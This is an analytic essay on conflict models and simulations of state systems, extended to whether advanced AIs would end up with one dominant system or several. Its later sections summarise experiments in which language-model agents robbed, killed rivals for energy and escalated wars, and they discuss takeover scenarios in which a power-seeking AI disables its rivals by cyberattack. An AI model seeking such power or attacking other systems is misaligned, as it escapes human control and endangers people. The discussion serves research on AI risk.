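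For example, if a predator needs 1.5 times its neighbour's resources, several predators can start growing in different parts of the grid and later meet as equals. If it needs three times as much, most predators never make a first conquest. The one that does, through a lucky series of draws, is then surrounded by states too small to resist it.

This result conflicts with Niou and Ordeshook's model, in which threatened states save themselves by changing partners. The results differ partly because their three states were close enough in size for any two to defeat the third, whereas a large empire among many tiny states may outweigh all the allies its next victim can reach.

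Lazer doubts that the finding applies to a world that already consists of a few great powers, such as nineteenth-century Europe. He also points to the seemingly harmless assumption that each square produces its own random quantity of resources. A state's total is the sum over its squares, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out in a large state.

The effect can be large. Suppose each square's output typically varies by 50 percent around its average, and a predator needs 1.5 times its rival's resources to attack. If two rivals have four squares each, each reaches that ratio in about 13 percent of periods, compared with about 0.3 percent if they have 25 squares each. Two large empires would then look like a stable balance of power mainly because of how the program adds up random numbers.

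Cederman also tried a version in which larger states extract fewer resources per unit of size. In the valley, this change would move Hirshleifer's limit. If a tribe with land *L* can raise only $L^a$ units of resources, with *a* below 1, the ratio of the armies is the ratio of the holdings raised to the power *a*, and a lead shrinks as long as

$$m < \frac{1}{a}$$

With *a* = 0.5, a tribe with four times as much land raises only twice as many resources, and the border is stable up to *m* = 2. Rivals can therefore survive even when battles are decisive, if tribes govern their distant provinces poorly.

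### Why most runs end with one state

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, ran a larger model 200 times. Fifty states begin on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces and collect one unit of resources per province each period. Each state attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat if it estimates its chance of winning at more than one half, and a state at war with several neighbours must split its forces. The winner takes one province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its other provinces become independent.

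A run stopped when only one state was left or when no state had fought for 50 periods. Most runs ended with only one state.

The model was built to study overconfidence. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor *α* when it judges its chances of winning, but true resources decide the war. States with *α* above 1 overestimate themselves and start more wars than others. Many of them are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row and become large. In one typical run, the states that prevailed overestimated their resources by a factor of about four.

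Overconfidence also removes the conditions for peace between neighbours, as a short calculation shows. State A sees a chance above one half when $\alpha_A R_A > R_B$, and state B does when $\alpha_B R_B > R_A$. Neither wants to attack only if $R_A/R_B$ is at most $1/\alpha_A$ and at least $\alpha_B$, and such a ratio exists only if

$$\alpha_A\,\alpha_B \le 1$$

Two states that both judge their strength correctly stay at peace only if they are exactly equal. If both underestimate themselves by half, they can stay at peace as long as neither has more than twice the other's resources. If both overestimate themselves fourfold, at least one of them always wants to attack.

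States could also be more cautious and attack only when they believe they are much stronger. Two states with *α* = 4 would have a peaceful ratio only if both required at least a fourfold advantage before attacking. But Johnson and colleagues find that a higher threshold favours overconfident states even more, because accurate states then pass up wars they would probably win. They suggest that defensive alliances could protect weak states, but their model has none. They also note that such alliances need more coordination than joint attacks on a weak neighbour.

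This account includes no limit on decisiveness. The grid model has a decisiveness parameter, but it enters a different formula from *m*, so the two numbers are not comparable. The more important difference is what the winner receives. In the valley, the armies redivide all the land in every round, whereas in the grid model the loser hands over a province, so the stronger side gains ground on average whenever it wins more than half the wars.

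The table shows how this difference affects the leader's average gain per round, in units of land, when one side holds 55 units and the other 45, both fight with equal intensity, and the ratio formula applies. In the last row, each side stakes a tenth of its holdings and the winner takes the loser's stake.

| What the winner gets | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The armies redivide all the land | −2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
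| The winner takes one unit from the loser | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| The winner takes the loser's stake | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

If each war moves a fixed piece of land, the leader gains at any decisiveness *m* above zero. The limit of 1 applies again if the weaker side risks less land than the stronger one, because it then gains more from a victory than it loses in a defeat. A simulation can therefore end with one state because every victory wins the same amount of land, even if fighting in it was not highly decisive.

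Conquest can also set off more conquest. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001) starts from the English physicist Lewis Richardson's finding that wars become rarer in a regular proportion as they grow larger. In data on wars between states from 1820 to 1997, each time the death toll is multiplied by ten, wars at least that deadly become about 2.6 times as rare. Cederman compares the state system to a sandpile on which grains fall steadily, causing mostly small slides and occasionally an enormous one.

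In his explanation, a conquest strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, which gives both sides' neighbours new opportunities or fears. The fighting spreads until deterrence or the difficulty of controlling more territory stops it. His model still produces the same kind of distribution of wars after small shifts in the balance between attack and defence. He says his main aim was to generate the pattern, and he did not test it extensively under other assumptions. If the mechanism is right, a system of states can be quiet for a long time and then lose many members at once, much as six Chinese kingdoms fell to Qin within ten years.

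### Settings that keep several states alive

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng tested Jared Diamond's idea, from *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), that geography kept Europe divided and made China easier to unite. Their model divides Eurasia into small hexagonal cells, each of which begins as an independent state. A cell's resources depend on how productive its farmland is. Neighbouring states fight, and richer states are more likely to win, but difficult terrain such as mountains, seas and deserts makes conquest harder.

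In the simulations, China tends to unite under one state while Europe stays divided among several. Either the terrain or the location of productive land was enough on its own to produce this contrast. Northern China had a large, fertile and connected plain from which a state could expand, while mountains and water separate Europe's productive regions.

The states follow the same rules of fighting at both ends of the continent, so a difference in *m* cannot explain the result. But the mountains hardly changed between 1500 and 1900, so geography alone cannot explain why Europe lost most of its states in that period. The simulation also reproduces a contrast that was already known, which is a weaker test than predicting an unknown one.

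*A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* simulates small human groups, and several survive without the model relying on mountains. A group's probability of winning a war rises in proportion to its size, which corresponds to *m* = 1. After about 100 simulated years, some groups fuse into larger ones, which spread quickly, mainly by outnumbering their enemies. Many small groups and many large ones then coexist, with few in between, for hundreds of years. The article predicts that under a square law, or *m* = 2, the same pattern would emerge faster and favour large groups more. This would directly compare two values of *m*, but the article offers it only as a prediction.

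One actor can also dominate without eliminating the others. The Strategist's *Modelling the Trump effect* presents a simulation of 20 states that start out equal. When they compete, one long-lived state becomes richer than all the middle powers combined, while other states remain weak and short-lived. When they cooperate more, there are more middle powers, and even the weakest states grow richer. Counting the surviving states would not reveal this difference, because a system with one dominant state and a dozen weak ones still has many members.

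Pepinsky objects to this whole line of work. He notes that the models usually treat states as the only actors, put them on a flat plane with edges, and let them fight only their neighbours, although states often go to war over distant allies. Political scientists disagree about each of these choices. More importantly, he argues that data from a simulation reflect the theory behind it and so cannot test it. Engineers can simulate an aircraft wing because physicists have already established how air behaves, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how states behave.

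Better simulations can answer only part of the objection. Researchers can vary the edges of the map or the rules of alliance and see whether the result changes, as Johnson and colleagues did for several of their settings. But simulations cannot show that real states attack whenever they think they have a better than even chance of winning. They are most useful for finding which assumptions affect the result, such as the size of the prize for winning a war.

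### When agents can give up fighting

The simulated states cannot change type, but in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents copy whichever neighbour is doing well. Each of the 10,000 agents is a cooperator, a defector or a fighter, and interacts with its four neighbours on a square grid in every round. Two cooperators who meet earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns *b*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors earn nothing.

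Any meeting with a fighter becomes a contest. Both sides stake part of their accumulated resources, the ratio formula sets each side's chance of winning, and the winner takes the loser's stake. The formula's exponent, which de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call the technology parameter, is the same quantity as *m*. All agents lose 10 percent of their resources every round. At the end of each round, each agent looks at a random neighbour and is likely to copy its strategy if the neighbour is richer.

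Cooperators and fighters can coexist indefinitely in this world when *m* is low. At *m* = 0.45, fighters survive if agents stake more than about 40 percent of their resources on contests. When the temptation to defect is small, fighters are most numerous at a stake of about 80 percent, making up more than 40 percent of the population. Their numbers fall at higher stakes because losses grow along with winnings.

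Fighters can also protect cooperators. Defectors do well beside cooperators but poorly beside fighters, so fighters let cooperation survive at a temptation *b* of up to about 1.8, well above the level at which defectors would otherwise spread. When *b* is higher than about 1.8, cooperators tend to disappear. Nobody then produces anything, and the remaining agents compete for a shrinking stock, which resembles the rounds of Duffy and Kim's experiment in which all ten players chose predation.

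Once *m* exceeds about 0.6, fighters die out whatever they stake, including at *m* values of 1.5, 2.5 and 5. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues explain that cooperators are usually richer than fighters, so a formula that favours the richer side favours cooperators. The table shows this for a fighter who stakes 1 unit against a cooperator who stakes 4.

| Decisiveness | Fighter's chance of winning (percent) | Fighter's average gain |
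|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.1 | 47 | +1.33 |
| *m* = 0.45 | 35 | +0.74 |
| *m* = 0.6 | 30 | +0.52 |
| *m* = 1 | 20 | 0 |
| *m* = 1.5 | 11 | −0.44 |

The fighter's gain reaches zero at *m* = 1, but fighters fail before that point because they need to do more than break even in contests. They produce nothing, lose a tenth of their wealth every round, and must stay rich enough for others to copy them.

This seems to reverse Hirshleifer's first condition, since high decisiveness removes the fighters rather than the balance. But in the valley every tribe both farms and fights, and a rich tribe uses its wealth to take more land, while the cooperators in the grid defend themselves when attacked but never start a contest. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues also count how many agents follow each strategy and never remove anyone, so their results do not show whether one agent ends up with most of the wealth.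 Cooperators and fighters also could not coexist if agents lost nothing, or everything, each round.

### Agents that run on language models

In all these models, a researcher wrote the rule that determines when an agent attacks. For a language-model agent, the researcher instead describes the agent's situation in words to a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text, which outputs an action. The simulation then carries out the action, updates the world and describes the new situation to the model.

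An early example is *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its agents are motivated mainly by survival. They own food and land, and each day they can farm, trade or fight others for resources. At first they robbed one another freely, but later they submitted to one agent as sovereign, and the conflict gave way to a peaceful order. Dai and colleagues compare this sequence to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which people escape a war of all against all by handing their rights to a ruler.

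The match with Hobbes is impressive only if the agents could easily have done something else. Language models are trained on books and web pages that surely include *Leviathan* and many summaries of it, so an agent prompted with farming, land, robbery and submission may continue Hobbes's story. The available actions also matter. If a program lets agents submit to a stronger agent but not form a council of equals, a ruler is a likely result, and an arrangement like that of the Valencia farmers is impossible.

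Later studies tried to give the agents fewer instructions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), by Masumori and Ikegami, gave them no survival goal, only information about their surroundings and a list of possible actions. The study used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents lived on a grid inspired by Sugarscape, an artificial society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in 1996.

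An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and dies when its energy reaches zero. Reproducing takes 150 units. Each agent can see the 5-by-5 square of cells around it and exchange messages in ordinary language with agents in a 7-by-7 square. It can also gather energy, share it with other agents or attack them.

When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. When it was scarce, agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed others for their energy. The attack rate passed 80 percent in the strongest models under extreme scarcity. In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure behind a lethal poison zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 percent.

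The language-model agents attacked more when energy was scarce, whereas the tribes in the valley do not fight harder as their income approaches the viability minimum. If contenders behave like the agents, the minimum leads to more fighting as well as removing those that fall below it. A bad harvest could then set off attacks among rivals whose border had been stable for generations.

Other experiments produce failures without any fighting. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, which collapses if together they take too much. Only the most capable of the 15 models tested kept the stock going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of cases, although the agents could talk to one another. This is close to Hirshleifer's amorphy because nobody can fence off the fish, and the danger is overuse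 rather than conquest.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models they tested escalated conflicts to some degree, often by building up arms and in rare cases by using nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote each nation's history and foreign-policy aims, so the nations' behaviour reflects the prompts as well as the models.

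Together, the experiments show that language-model agents can rob, arm, share and submit to a leader without a programmer writing rules for when to do so. They give much weaker evidence about when a population of such agents will stay divided, partly because the agents in a run often use the same model and so resemble copies of one player more than independent rivals. If that model tends to submit when threatened, a ruler may emerge quickly, and a hundred more runs with it would only show the same tendency again. Newer models may also behave differently from those of 2024 and 2025.

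The experiments also mainly tested whether conflict or order appears, not how it depends on the decisiveness of fighting. Comparing *m* = 0.8 with *m* = 1.2 would be easy to program. If one agent took over in half the runs at the lower value and in 80 percent at the higher one, about forty runs at each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Such a comparison would need controls for what the models have read. A researcher could replace words such as "land", "rob" and "sovereign" with invented ones and keep the payoffs the same. If a ruler emerged only with the familiar words, the models would probably be reproducing a story from their training data. The researcher could also test simple programs under the same rules, using ones that choose at random or always pick the action with the best immediate payoff. If these programs produced a ruler as often as the language models did,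 the rules of the simulation would explain the result, regardless of what the models had learned from Hobbes.

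## Will a world of many AI agents stay divided?

The experiments with language-model agents give little evidence about whether a population of such agents would stay divided. Writers who expect far more capable AI instead ask how quickly one system could pull ahead of its rivals, and whether it could use its lead to disable them. The outcome is unipolar if one AI, or whoever controls it, shapes the future alone, and multipolar if several AIs shape it. Hirshleifer's examples were seals, gangs and states, so applying his quantities to AI relies on analogy, and the calculations that do so are illustrations not based on measurements.

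### The case for one dominant AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a unipolar outcome in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a *singleton*. He argues that the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could form a singleton if it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination.

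In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival starts six months later. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI drives most of its own improvement, and the last stage then takes only three months. The leader finishes in month 12, when its rival is still three months short of the fast stage.

The example works because the lead is longer than the fast stage. If the rival had started only one month later, it would have entered the fast stage in month 10 and reached superintelligence in month 13.

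The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how many such AIs to expect. They model it as a race between attack and defence, and assume that each AI seeks power and can improve itself. The leader prepares an attack because a rival could later interfere with its goals, and the follower prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables any AI that has no defence yet.

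Let *L* be the time by which the follower lags behind, *A* the time needed to prepare an attack and *D* the time needed to prepare a defence. Both AIs take the same time *T* to become capable of either. The earliest attack comes at time *T* + *A* and the earliest defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. Since *T* appears in both, it cancels, and the leader wins if

$$A < L + D$$

The leader wins if preparing an attack takes less time than preparing a defence, even if it has almost no lead. It also wins if its lead is longer than the time an attack takes. Someone who expects leads of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 percent or more. But if the lead averages 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence takes about 3, the chance is about 0.3 percent.

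In this model, an attack succeeds completely if it comes a day before the defence is ready and fails if it comes a day later. In Hirshleifer's terms, this is a contest with extremely high decisiveness (*m*), which the model assumes rather than shows to be true of AI conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later work could use a contest success function of Hirshleifer's kind, which would give the leader only a probability of winning.

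They also let each AI weigh the gains from victory against the losses from a failed attack. An AI then almost always attacks unless failure brings a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. They think bargaining does not help, because the leader would still gain by attacking after receiving concessions.

More rivals make a single dominant power less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. For example, if each attack had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the leader would defeat all ten of its rivals only 35 percent of the time. But if all ten ran the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and the chance would stay close to 90 percent. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself.

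### The case for lasting plurality

People who expect several AIs to coexist doubt that one could pull ahead fast enough to dominate the rest. They argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns, since each further cut in a language model's prediction errors requires multiplying the training resources. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has likewise required ever more research effort.

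Hardware is another limit. An AI might design a better chip in a day, but factories, power stations and data centres take months or years to build. And if training a successor takes three to six months, a leader three months ahead can complete at most one round of self-improvement before its rival starts the same round.

The size of the leader's advantage depends on how its lead compares with how long capability takes to double. If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. A close race therefore leads to dominance only if progress becomes much faster than it has been.

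Even a leading AI that could defeat any single rival might lose to several together. The weaker AIs would have the same reason to combine as the threatened states in Niou and Ordeshook's model. But they would have to notice the threat in time, and the historical cases that Wohlforth and colleagues studied suggest that states often did not.

### How decisive would conflict between AIs be?

Hirshleifer's first condition for stable anarchy is that putting more effort into fighting than a rival brings only modestly better results. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look to research on cybersecurity, since AIs could attack one another through the computers they run on. They cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), who describe how the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more. When both invest little, each finds only a few of the flaws in the defender's software, and the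 two sides are unlikely to find the same ones. With enough investment, the defender can find and repair nearly all of them.

To see how this affects decisiveness, suppose the defender's software has 20 flaws, and each unit of search effort has a 50% chance of finding each flaw the searcher has not yet found. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

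| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Attacker's chance of success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 46 |
| 10 | 5 | 47 |
| 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |

When both sides spend 5 units, doubling the attacker's effort raises its chance of success by one percentage point, because it has already found almost everything. Two more units of defence cut the attacker's chance from 46 to 14 percent. When both sides invest heavily, extra attacking effort therefore adds little to its chance, as in the ratio formula when *m* is low.

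This calculation assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. Suppose instead that the leader's AI can recognise three flaws that its rival's AI cannot. With five units of effort, it would find at least one of the three almost every time, however much effort the rival put into defence. A slightly more capable AI would win nearly every contest, as if *m* were very high. So whether a small lead is decisive in cyber conflict depends on whether a better AI finds new kinds of flaws or only finds the same ones faster.

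A lead compounds only if victories make later victories easier. An AI that seized a rival's chips could use them for its next attack, much as a tribe uses captured land to support a larger army. Copying a rival's model is different, because the victim still has the original. Such copying mostly helps whoever is behind, so it would narrow the gap.

Rounds of conflict could also pass much faster among AIs than among states, so a balance that looks permanent among states could fail within a year among AIs with the same *m*. In the valley, a leader with 55 percent of the land needs roughly 290 rounds to reach 97 percent when *m* is 1.01. That would take almost three centuries if rivals redivided the land once a year, but less than ten months if AI agents contested computing power every day.

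### Cheap copies and the number of rivals

Hirshleifer's second condition requires every contender to earn enough to survive. Training a leading AI model is expensive, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing, and each copy needs only enough computing power to run. The viability minimum *y* is therefore small in the formula for the number of rivals, $N = m + R(1-m)/y$. The table treats the valley's 100 units of resources as computing power and compares the earlier minimum of 5 with a minimum of 0.05.

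| Decisiveness | Rivals that can survive if *y* = 5 | Rivals that can survive if *y* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| *m* = 0.9 | 2 | 200 |
| *m* = 0.96 | fewer than two | 80 |
| *m* = 0.99 | fewer than two | 20 |

If AI agents need few resources to survive, many rivals can coexist at levels of decisiveness where tribes would starve. This doesn't change the first condition, so one rival can still take over if the decisiveness parameter *m* is above 1. Even at *m* = 0.5, each of the thousand rivals would use half its computing power on fighting and have barely enough left to run.

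If contenders must keep training new models to avoid falling behind, the minimum resources each needs to survive may be much higher than the resources needed to run a copy. With a minimum of 15, only three could survive at *m* = 0.5. A world could then contain millions of AI agents but only a few independent contenders, each running many copies.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, following Bostrom, argue that as more projects try to build advanced AI, the gap in capability between the leader and the rest shrinks. This shortens the lag *L*, which helps the follower prepare its defence in time.

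### Copies as allies or rivals

Whether a million copies of an AI count as one contender or many depends on whether they act together. Some writers expect the copies to share goals and exchange information far faster than people can talk. Such a group could grow without the quarrels and shirking that weaken large human organisations.

In the conflict models, shirking helps protect anarchy, because tribes whose members shirk spend far less on fighting and can stay in balance at higher values of *m*. Copies that never shirk would fight harder and lose this protection.

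Copies that govern distant holdings well would remove another safeguard, the difficulty that large states have in raising resources from all their land.

Unity inside a group also makes a single large group more attractive. In Garfinkel's example, six people who all join one group gain only 1 each, because they spend most of their time guarding their shares from one another. Six copies that trusted one another completely would gain 6 each. Separate AIs that could merge as fully would save what they had spent guarding against each other, but they would gain land only when *m* is above 1, as in the example of the three rivals.

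Copies of the same model can also be rivals. Two competing companies may each use a copy to try to win the same customer, so the copies work against each other. In the experiments with language models, some agents robbed and attacked one another, even though the agents often ran on the same model. Whether copies behave as one force could depend on how developers instruct and train them.

### Outgrowing everyone without a fight

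One contender could also become dominant without attacking the others, if its economy grew faster than theirs. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes how this could happen. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size.

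The essay illustrates this with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting output, *k* is a constant and *t* is time. Under this formula, an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Two separate economies that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output would develop as follows.

| Output of the larger economy | Output of the smaller economy | Share of the larger (percent) |
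|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 150 | 67 | 69 |
| 600 | 100 | 86 |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98 |

The smaller economy nearly triples its output and still becomes insignificant next to the larger one. The formula has no *m*, but the lead compounds much as it does in the valley, because being larger brings a more than proportional gain. The formula cannot hold for long, since it implies infinite output in a finite time, and Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

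Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. (Multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 percent.) The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the others.

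According to Forethought, the strongest objection is that other countries can copy the leader. A country behind the frontier can imitate discoveries that the leader had to make for itself, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. The leader's companies would spread the technology too. They would earn most by selling AI services to places with factories and workers, such as Germany, where new machines would then be built. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort and cost the leader some income.

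RAND, where Hirshleifer once worked, describes the same disagreement. On one view, rivals invest and imitate until any early lead in AI disappears, and only the speed is uncertain. On the other, AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader permanently limit its rivals' ability to compete. A LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* gives one possible reason a lead could last. Once AIs do all the research, no human employees would know the secrets, so none could leak them or be recruited as spies. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

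### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Much of the argument about growth depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without additional people or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, and a 1 percent gain in this efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

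Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1 percent. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 index points raises research productivity by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point, because each gain then leads to another at least as large.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025. At 9 percent per point, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent, then 0.35 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. These gains fade just as the gains in land do in the valley when *m* is below 1.

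Cunningham and colleagues warn that the 4-fold figure is probably too high because it comes from the engineers' own reports. A survey of technical workers elsewhere found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, so feedback could become self-sustaining later. They also expect that relatively small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could then lead to large gaps in power.

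Whether all laboratories speed up together or one leaves the others behind is a separate question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several laboratories that use their AI to help with their own research and whose discoveries also reach competitors. It divides the strength of each feedback by the rate at which further research gets harder. If the ratio for a single laboratory is above 1, its improvements compound.

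His equations give a simple rule for two identical laboratories that learn from each other without delay. The gap between them grows if each laboratory's feedback from its own work exceeds its feedback from the other's by more than 1, and closes if the difference is less than 1. Suppose each has a feedback of 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's. The sum is 1.2, so progress across both feeds on itself, but the difference is only 0.2, so any gap closes. If the figures are 1.2 and 0.1, the difference is 1.1 and the gap grows. This difference plays the same role as *m* in the valley, where the limit is also 1. Several laboratories can therefore continue to coexist during rapid self-improvement if they learn enough from one another.

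In Burtsev's simulated examples, three closed laboratories with little exchange gradually drift apart, while three open ones together sustain the feedback that none could sustain alone. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the examples do not establish which case is closer to the real industry.

He also finds that a burst of self-improvement can end when the remaining discoveries become too hard. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to robots picking apples, and note that many observers think the agents have so far made only the easy discoveries. If so, a leader might gain a temporary advantage that shrinks as its rivals make the same discoveries.

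A temporary lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to seize something its rivals could not take back. Forethought gives the example of space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them after its rivals had caught up in technology.

Forethought thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though this is less likely. A company with $1 trillion of machines and factories would need about nine doublings to pass the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. That would take nine months at one doubling a month, but almost nine years at the essay's original estimate of one a year, giving rivals and governments plenty of time to respond. Forethought has since said that faster doubling seems more plausible if AI first improves rapidly through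 software.

### What a close race can show

Several AI labs now seem to be nearly level, which has led more people to expect that several AIs will coexist. The close race suggests that leads have not compounded so far, and it weakens the part of the argument for a single winner that depends on a long lag between the leader and its rivals.

A close race does not show that leads will never compound, nor does it make a lasting balance more likely. When the decisiveness parameter *m* is above 1, even a small lead compounds. At *m* = 1.5, a division of 51 to 49 becomes 91 to 9 after ten rounds. While the gap is small, luck and the timing of new releases can move the lead back and forth, so nobody can tell who will win. But someone still wins once one gap grows large enough.

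Similar test results also do not imply an equal division of resources. A company can lead the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point, which is Claude Opus 4.8's lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.7, without yet gaining a larger share of the world's chips. The race has also been close while, on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, AI's contribution to its own research was too weak to sustain acceleration. The close race is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if that contribution became strong enough.

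If the lag *L* between the leader and its rivals is close to zero, the leader wins only if preparing an attack takes less time than preparing a defence. The case that the world will stay divided then depends more on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers exploit them than on how close the competitors are.

### Which outcome is safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant AI would have only that chance of being on people's side, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be. People could also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Critics reply that developers who use similar methods may all succeed or all fail, in which case more AIs would add little protection. Competition might also gradually favour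 AIs that devote no resources to human welfare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AIs could harm people caught in the middle. Conflict could also use up most of the AIs' resources. In Hirshleifer's model, two equal rivals at *m* = 0.9 would have only 18 percent left for anything but fighting. A single ruler could leave far more for people, but nobody could make it do so. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that encouraging more AI projects to keep power divided would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AIs, or to detect and disable them in time.
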